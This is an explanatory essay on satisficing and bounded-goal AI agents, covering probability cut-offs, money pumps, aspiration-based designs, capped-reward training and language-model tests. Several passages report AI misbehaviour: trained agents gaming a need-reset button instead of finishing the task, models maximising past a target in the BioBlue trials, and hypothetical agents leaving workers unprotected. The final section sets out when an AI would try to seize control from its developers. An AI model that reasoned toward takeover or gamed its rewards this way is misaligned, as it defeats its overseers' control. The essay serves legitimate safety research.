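Suppose an agent gets ten units for making its paperclips and loses 1,000 units for every death it causes. There is a 0.0005 chance of a fire at its factory that would kill 50 workers. The agent could install free sprinklers that would save them all. With ε at 0.001, the agent values installing the sprinklers and not installing them at ten units each, so it may leave them out.

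If the agent let the ignored outcomes break ties, as Beckstead and Thomas do, it would install the free sprinklers. It would still refuse them if they cost a billionth of a unit, because the two policies would no longer be tied.

The anti-Pascaline satisficer can stop only because it is indifferent to further checks once its doubt is small enough. With this repair, it would break ties by ordinary expected utility and keep installing cameras for as long as they were free. Its designers would have to protect the workers in some other way.

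### A preference that depends on when the agent chooses

Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if it gets Z otherwise. For example, it should prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z.

Armstrong's agent violates this axiom. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a ticket has a 0.0015 chance (1.5ε) of paying 1,000 units. The agent values the ticket at 1.5 units, so it prefers the ticket to 1 unit for certain. Now suppose it will get one of the two only if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the ticket has only a 0.00075 chance (0.75ε) of paying, which the agent ignores, but the agent values a 0.5 chance of 1 unit at 0.5 units. It therefore prefers the unit before the toss and the ticket after the coin lands heads. The same reversal causes trouble for subagents in Armstrong's coupon worlds.

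A trader can exploit this reversal with a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the term for cases where agents pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Kosonen applies one of Gustafsson's money pumps to agents that ignore small probabilities.

Suppose an agent reapplies its cut-off whenever its beliefs change. It will receive 1 unit if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, a trader offers to leave the agent alone for a fee of 0.1 units. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer it the ticket in exchange for the unit.

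| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails | Clipped expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Refuse the fee and keep the unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuse the fee and take the ticket | 0.0015 chance of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would like to refuse the fee and keep the unit, but it knows that it will want the ticket if the coin lands heads. It expects that refusing would leave it with a plan it values at 0, so it pays the fee. Whichever way the coin lands, it ends up 0.1 units worse off than if it had turned down both offers. The trader could have charged almost half a unit. A maximiser wouldn't pay, because it would want the chance to take the ticket.

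An agent that never looks ahead would refuse this fee, but Kosonen reverses the scheme so that this agent does pay one. The agent now starts with the right to the ticket if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, it pays 0.1 units to swap that for the right to the certain unit on heads. If the coin lands heads, it gives up the unit to get the ticket back. It then has the ticket it would have had anyway, but has lost 0.1 units.

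Kosonen also describes a scheme that exploits the agent's willingness to overpay for a tiny increase in probability that crosses the cut-off. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the other money pumps because the agent at least gets something for its money.

The forum post *Money pumping* argues that agents are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the axioms of expected utility theory. The anti-Pascaline satisficer departs from them very little. If its utilities lie between 0 and 10, and it has only a lower cut-off of 0.001, clipping can raise a policy's value by at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, whereas there would be no such limit if its utility were unbounded. A trader who used the coin toss against it would therefore have to charge less than 0.02 units, or a fiftieth of a paperclip, each time.

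### Keeping to the plan

Armstrong's original agent avoids these losses by choosing its whole policy in advance. Before the toss, it calculates that the best policy is to refuse the fee and keep the unit, and it follows that policy even when the coin lands heads and the ticket looks better. More generally, if one policy gives the agent 0.1 units more than another in every state, the first policy's clipped expected utility is also 0.1 higher. The agent therefore can't choose a policy that is certain to leave it a fixed amount worse off than another available policy would.

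Philosophers call this way of acting resolute choice. It assumes an agent that foresees every offer a trader might make and never reconsiders its plan. Armstrong acknowledged that real agents have too little memory and foresight to do this perfectly. An agent that forgets its plan, or has to make a new one after something unexpected happens, becomes vulnerable again.

Kosonen's main objection is that the agent may commit itself to a terrible choice. Suppose it will receive 1 unit unless an event with a probability of 0.002 occurs. If the event occurs, the agent can accept nothing, or take a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of losing a million units and a 51 per cent chance of gaining 1. At the start, the policy of taking the gamble has a 0.00098 chance of ending in the loss. With ε at 0.001, the agent ignores that chance and values the policy at 1. It values the policy of accepting nothing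 at 0.998, because that policy has a 0.002 chance of yielding nothing. The agent therefore commits itself to the gamble, and it would do the same if the possible loss were a trillion units.

An agent free to reconsider would turn the gamble down once the event had occurred. But Kosonen points out that even this agent would lock in the gamble beforehand if it could. It would therefore choose to decide without knowing whether the event had occurred, although it could find out for free. A defender can reply that this criticism assumes what it is meant to prove, because calling the commitment irrational just means that the agent should have preferred the other policy from the start. The reply is logically fair, but designers would still have to accept an agent that might go through with the gamble.

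Kosonen also considered a rule against paying for anything the agent could have for less. The rule blocks the trader's original offer, but the trader can get round it by changing the odds very slightly, so that the agent is no longer buying exactly what it already had. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the money pump for independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

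A defender could also question the agent's reason for paying, which is a prediction about how it would choose if it refused. The prediction relies on the assumption that the agent would choose rationally after refusing. But refusing would be a mistake by the agent's own standards, and it isn't obvious that an agent should expect to choose rationally after making a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct a money pump that doesn't need this assumption. Their money pump applies to agents whose choices depend on whether they know the odds, not to agents with a cut-off, but it does suggest that rejecting the assumption may not be a lasting defence.

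### Small changes to likely outcomes

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that tail discounting doesn't reliably keep tiny probabilities from dominating an agent's decisions, because many important decisions involve small changes to probabilities that are already large. If it did, a designer might accept the cut-off's other faults.

Suppose humanity has an even chance of going extinct soon, and its survival would allow another 10^16 people to live. An action that reduces the chance of extinction by 10^−12 would then save 10,000 lives on average. The probabilities of extinction and survival are both far above the cut-off, so Armstrong's agent counts the change in full, as a maximiser would. If each life is worth one unit, the agent would let 9,999 people die to achieve a change in probability too small for anyone to notice. Tarsney points out that voting, efforts to prevent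 extinction and nearly all the other practical cases people argue about also involve small changes to probabilities that are not themselves small.

A stricter rule would have the agent always prefer a certain gain of a fixed size to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the outcomes. Tarsney proves that such an agent must have circular preferences. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, and the agent prefers a certain gain of one unit to any shift of 0.001 in probability. It starts with 1,001 units in every state. Each trade adds one unit in every state, then takes 1,001 units from a single state, a different one each time. After 1,000 trades, the agent has 1,000 units in every state, one fewer than it started with.

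| Trades made | States already reduced | Units in each reduced state | Units in every other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1,001 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,003 |
| 999 | 999 | 999 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |

The agent accepts every trade because each one improves 999 states and worsens only one. After 1,000 trades, it has 1,000 units for certain instead of the 1,001 it started with. It must also prefer 1,001 units to 1,000, so its preferences are cyclic.

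Armstrong's agent, with ε at 0.001, would accept one trade and refuse the next. After one trade, the chance of getting only 1 unit is exactly 0.001, so the agent ignores it and values its position at 1,002. A second trade would raise the chance of a low payoff to 0.002, which the agent can't ignore, and reduce the value to about 1,001. A maximiser wouldn't make any of the trades. Armstrong's agent avoids the circle because it counts small shifts in probability once they add up to more than the cut-off. For the same reason, it can sacrifice thousands of people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

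Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that does ignore such shifts. It favours an option that is better than another at almost every percentile, even if it is far worse at the rest. The rule leads to circular preferences, but if the agent ignores only differences below 10^−15, a trader would need about 10^15 trades to complete a circle, so anyone is unlikely to exploit the agent this way.

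Tarsney prefers to let agents leave some pairs of options unranked. Such an agent could keep trading, treat each choice as a commitment for the future, and stop before completing the cycle. In the example, it could make 999 trades and refuse the last one. That is consistent, but it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with 999 units, two fewer than it started with. Tarsney accepts that taking this freedom to its limit may be unreasonable.

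These arguments don't show that agents must be reckless. The proof about circular preferences rules out a stricter rule than Armstrong's, and Beckstead and Thomas find serious faults on both sides.

### A threshold based on the agent's reliability

Defenders of a cut-off still need a reason for where they put it. One possible reason is that evidence can be too coarse to support very small probabilities. An engineer can learn that a machine fails once in 2,000 runs, but nobody could tell whether a mugger's story has a probability of 10^−15 or 10^−18. This reason justifies ignoring the mugger better than it justifies ignoring a lottery with calculable odds, such as one that pays only if a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row (a chance of about 10^−15). It also supports a cut-off far below 0.001, because people can often measure risks of about 0.001 quite well.

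In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI agent estimate the probability that it is badly mistaken about everything because its reasoning or perception has failed, perhaps through faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. Razdan gives 10^−10 as a possible figure for a well-designed system. The agent uses this probability as a threshold and discards any less likely possibility before calculating expected utilities. Razdan argues that evidence for such a possibility would always be better evidence that the agent was malfunctioning.

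That argument works for a stranger who tears open the sky, but not for every improbable event. Suppose a lottery ticket has one chance in 10^12 of winning, and the agent sees the winning numbers match its ticket. Before the draw, a malfunction was 100 times more likely than a win. But if only one malfunction in 10,000 would produce this particular experience, the agent should now consider a win 100 times more likely than a malfunction.

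Razdan's agent also considers possibilities one at a time, so it can miss a danger that takes many unlikely forms, like the million diseases from unhealthy food. Armstrong's bounds would add these possibilities together. Razdan keeps the philosopher Nicholas Smith's condition that the threshold can't exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. This stops the agent from ignoring every outcome, but the agent can still miss a danger of this kind.

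In the paperclip maker's case, there is a different reason to link the cut-off to reliability. None of its checks can rule out a malfunction, since a broken agent may misread every check. It can stop only if its cut-off is above the probability of such a failure, with some room for ordinary doubts about its clips.

A threshold tied to an agent's own chance of malfunctioning lets less reliable agents ignore larger risks. An agent with a 10^−10 chance of malfunctioning would take almost any danger to people seriously, while one with a 0.001 chance could ignore a 0.0009 chance of killing someone. Razdan suggests that groups of agents could use a lower threshold, because a majority is less likely to fail than a single member. If three agents each fail independently with probability 0.001, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. Copies of the same program would gain much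 less, because they would often fail together. For grave but very unlikely dangers such as a nuclear meltdown, Razdan would rely on separate safety analyses with their own thresholds.

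## Agents that aim at a target range

An agent can also settle for enough utility without ignoring any probabilities, if its goal has a maximum as well as a minimum. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, posted in April 2017, Armstrong described a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds, q and r. Unlike an ordinary satisficer, this agent can't always accept a maximiser's choice, because the expected utility of that choice may be above the upper bound.

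### When more is too much

In Armstrong's example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses one of them as its utility.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always choose the larger number | 2/3 |
| Choose the larger if both are above 1/2, otherwise choose at random | 25/48 |
| Always choose at random | 1/2 |
| Always choose the smaller number | 1/3 |

If the range is a narrow band around 1/2, the agent can choose at random, but it can't become a maximiser, because a maximiser gets 2/3, which is outside the band. If the band is around 2/3, the agent has to maximise, since no policy does better than 2/3. The upper bound therefore rules out maximising only if it is below the best result the agent could get.

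The second policy shows that the agent need not act like a maximiser of any natural utility function. The policy's expected utility is ¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48. Armstrong's post gives 19/48 because it uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 for the average of the larger number when both are above 1/2.

Armstrong claimed only that the agent doesn't turn into a maximiser directly. With a band around 1/2, it could still toss a coin and become a maximiser on heads and a minimiser on tails, because maximising would give 2/3 and minimising 1/3, which average to 1/2.

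The agent may also prefer not to know things. Armstrong considered a version whose range of acceptable values has a gap. Suppose such an agent accepts anything below 0.2 or above 0.8, and has one policy worth 0.1 and another worth 0.9. If it sees a coin toss and then uses the first policy on heads and the second on tails, either choice is acceptable once the coin has landed. But before the toss the plan is worth 0.5, which falls in the gap, so the agent would rather not see the coin.

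A paperclip maker whose target range has an upper bound has a reason to stop checking. Suppose its utility is capped at ten clips, its target range for expected utility is 9.85 to 9.95, and it has ten clips with a doubt of 0.01. Its expected utility is 9.9, so it can stop. It would refuse extra cameras that helped it cut its doubt to 0.001, because its expected utility would rise to 9.99, above its range. The anti-Pascaline satisficer, by contrast, is indifferent to extra cameras once its doubt is small enough.

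The agent also has a reason to preserve some chance of failure. If it reassesses its position after each piece of evidence, and an inspector's report lowers its doubt to 0.001, it has to bring its expected utility back down. It could melt one clip with probability 0.1, making its expected utility 0.999 × 9.9 ≈ 9.89.

### A tiny chance that lands in the range

An agent that counts clips beyond ten can make up for a doubt it can't remove. If that doubt is 0.0012, ten clips have an expected value of 9.988. If the target range is 9.99 to 10.01, the agent can make an eleventh clip with a probability of 0.01, which raises the expected value to about 9.998. With the same doubt, the anti-Pascaline satisficer with ε at 0.001 would keep checking forever.

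But counting the extra clips also allows the agent to accept long shots, as it does for a satisficer with only a lower bound. An agent that wants between 9 and 11 expected clips can accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, which has an expected value of ten clips. The upper bound doesn't exclude larger gambles either. A 10^−100 chance of 10^103 clips has an expected value of 1,000 clips, but the agent can reduce that to ten by taking the gamble with a probability of one in a hundred.

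A mugger can disrupt this agent even without asking for anything. If he convinces it that there is a 10^−100 chance he will make 10^102 paperclips whatever the agent does, the expected value of every policy rises by 100, and none of the agent's usual plans falls within its target range.

The table compares four ways of setting the range.

| Goal | Ten clips with a doubt of 0.01 | 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips |
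|---|---|---|
| Expected clips between 9 and 11 | 9.9 (acceptable) | 10 (acceptable) |
| Expected clips between 9 and 11, counting none beyond ten | 9.9 (acceptable) | 10^−99 (too low) |
| Clipped expected clips between 9 and 11, with ε at 0.001 | 9.9 (acceptable) | 0 (too low) |
| Probability of at least ten clips between 0.98 and 0.995 | 0.99 (acceptable) | 10^−100 (too low) |

When the goal is small, a range and a cap let the agent stop and keep it from gambling, so it doesn't need a cut-off. When the goal is too large for a cap, the agent needs some other protection against long shots.

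### Passing the target from step to step

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes a group's work on agents that aim at targets, which the group calls aspirations. A target applies to the expected total of something measurable, such as apples or degrees of temperature, and the agent doesn't treat more of it as better.

An agent can crudely hit any achievable target by working out the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach, then randomly either maximising or minimising. Heitzig's group warns that an agent asked to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

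Their own method spreads the work over many moderate steps. In one example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

| Action | Lowest expected apples | Highest expected apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
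| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot's target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so it can take the bus and keep that relative position wherever it ends up. If it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It averages 3.75 by buying three apples with probability ¾ and six with probability ¼. If it arrives too late, the only possible total is 0. The overall average is still ⅔ × 3.75 + ⅓ × 0 = 2.5.

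If the robot considers only walking and staying at home, neither can give it 2.5, so it chooses between them at random, walking with probability 5/6. When it walks, it has to buy the smaller amount, exactly as a minimiser would. The group suggests replacing the highest and lowest totals with those of two more moderate policies, so that the agent ends up at an extreme less often.

The robot can work backwards from the end, finding the highest and lowest totals for each pair of situation and action, so it never compares whole policies. With three possible actions in each of 100 situations, there are only 300 such pairs but about 5 × 10^47 policies. Armstrong's anti-Pascaline agent can't use this shortcut as it stands, because the right choice in one situation can depend on what might have happened in others, as in his coupon worlds.

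*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several measures at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit in total, apples or oranges, for no more than one euro each. For d measures, the agent first needs d + 1 reference policies whose average results surround a point in the target region. With two measures, the three results form a triangle. The agent then passes the target along inside that shape, much as the robot does between its highest and lowest totals.

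The group could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, so they ran simulations. Each random environment had ten steps, with two actions per step and two possible results per action. They did 1,000 runs for each number of measures, d, from one to eight. The average number of policies tried was below 2d + 1, which is 17 for eight measures. The simulations did not test whether the agent behaves safely.

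### Choosing among acceptable actions

Many policies can hit the same target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low, stay close to how people usually do the task, or avoid situations in which a malfunctioning agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against minimising any of these completely. Their agent would choose at random, with safer actions more likely, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

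Simple criteria can have unintended results, as Heitzig's series shows with an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can take at most six a day. One criterion discourages targets near the limits of what is still possible, and the agent takes six apples on each of the first two days. Another discourages extreme daily amounts, and the agent does nothing for four days, then has to take the maximum on the last two.

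Dima and colleagues assume that the agent always knows what situation it is in, so their formal model leaves out the endless checker's problem. If the agent instead gives probability 0.99 to having ten clips and 0.01 to having none, a target average of 9.9 lets it stop. But an agent that also minimised variance would go on checking, because its doubt leaves a variance of 0.99. If it removed all doubt and then made ten clips nine times out of ten and nine otherwise, the average would still be 9.9 but the variance would be only 0.09. Every reduction in doubt would bring the variance closer to 0.09, which is a good reason to follow their advice against minimising variance completely.

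The variance criterion helps with unlikely gambles. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips meets a target of ten, but its variance is about 10^102, while ten guaranteed clips have none. An agent that gave variance any noticeable weight would almost always choose the guaranteed clips. A target for the probability of success would also exclude the gamble, and the method can handle such targets by counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0.

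### Training an agent to want enough

The shopping robot has a correct model of its small world. In a two-month project supervised by Heitzig, Dumas studied agents that have to learn from rewards instead (*Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, 2023). The accompanying post, *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, describes tests in three environments: a repeated choice between slot machines, a boat race on a grid, and an empty grid with an exit. The rewards were scaled so that a maximiser would get 1.

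The simplest agents aimed for a fixed point between the lowest and highest value at every step. With the slot machines, the final reward rose in proportion to that setting, but in the boat race the relationship was roughly quadratic, so aiming halfway didn't produce half the reward. Agents that passed a target from step to step also did worse than expected. Early in training they underestimated the reward they could get, so they began each episode by maximising and overshot. Later they learned to avoid rewards towards the end of an episode to bring the average down.

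An agent with a target has to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring, whereas a maximiser only has to identify the best action. When Dumas trained the estimates separately for a million steps, passing the target along worked as well as a simpler method that subtracts each reward from the target once it is received, both with the slot machines and in the boat race. Results in the empty grid remained poor.

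A commenter worried that a powerful agent of this kind would try unreasonably hard to maximise its chance of getting exactly the right number of apples. The reply was that the agent aims for an average over many trials and doesn't try to maximise that chance. This gives the agent one less reason to check endlessly, but it also means that a long shot can meet the target.

Even a firm limit on reward doesn't ensure that training produces an agent that does its job. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, the agents got rewards for relieving three "needs" (seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors). The rewards for relieving needs could total at most 0.75 per episode. Some agents also had a button that reset all the needs to zero.

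Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the task, but with it only two did. In a second task, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none of 20 did with it. On all 200 layouts checked for each task, finishing could earn more than the 0.75 available to an agent that never finished, so pressing the button without finishing wasn't the best strategy. The best strategies Metoyer found with the button pressed it once or twice and still finished, but the trained agents acted almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in every run of the door task. The cap had limited what an agent could gain by cheating, but the button still interfered with learning.

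### Do language models stop at a target?

Language models have no separate decision rule that designers could replace with a target range, but people can give them a bounded goal and watch what they do. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in simple text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps for each model. In one task, the model had to keep a number close to a target. At each step, it could add to the number or leave it alone, and the number then changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but when the number was more than ten away from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target.

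Both models mostly kept a single number on target. With two independent numbers, they often succeeded for a while and then let one keep growing. In one trial, starting at step 31, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added to the second number by five at almost every step. By step 100, that number was 10,978 above its target of 100. At step 99, the model added 325, which earned 325 points and lost about 110,000 under the stated rules. In another trial, it did well for 41 steps but finished 227 above the target.

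In another task, the models had to divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 to the end. A hint about balance improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

The models saw exact readings at every step, so they had no doubt to reduce and were not endless checkers. They could have stopped adding at any time. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or fallen back on maximising, but the tests don't distinguish between these explanations. The single-number results fit Young's observation that current models are satisficers, but the runaway trials don't. The study shows that such failures happen but not how common they are today, because it gives no overall failure rate and both models date from 2024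 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Keeping an AI satisfied

If developers can't build a target into an AI, they might still find out what it wants and provide enough of it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this for unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy, such as wanting a high score, as long as nobody catches the AI acting dangerously. Developers would look for something to give the AI that it values as much as a 99 per cent chance of getting whichever of these things it wants most.

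The AI must also believe that the payments will continue. Call the value of getting what it most wants 1, so that the payment is worth 0.99, and let c be its confidence that the developers will keep paying. Cooperating is then worth 0.99c, and an attempt to seize control that succeeds with probability p is worth p. The AI has a reason to try only if

p > 0.99c.

If c is 0.999, the AI needs a chance of success above about 98.9 per cent. If c is 0.5, a chance of just under 50 per cent is enough.

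Giving the AI the full amount wouldn't remove the danger, because a capped maximiser would still choose whichever source was more certain to provide it. If it were 99.95 per cent sure that the developers would deliver and 99.99 per cent sure that it could seize control, it would seize control to gain that slight extra certainty. An anti-Pascaline satisficer with ε set at 0.001 would ignore both chances of failure, since both are smaller than ε. It would then be indifferent between the two options, with no reason either to seize control or to refrain.

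Redwood Research doesn't expect payments to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity. A weaker AI might overestimate its chances of success, or suspect that developers had planted its memories of being paid. Payments could also backfire if the AI also has ambitious goals, since satisfying its modest wants would leave it free to pursue the ambitious ones. A satisfied AI might become lazy, and training it to work harder could make it want more than the developers can easily provide.

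It is also hard to find out what would satisfy an AI. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 read a draft of the proposal and could choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having the kind of preferences the proposal describes.
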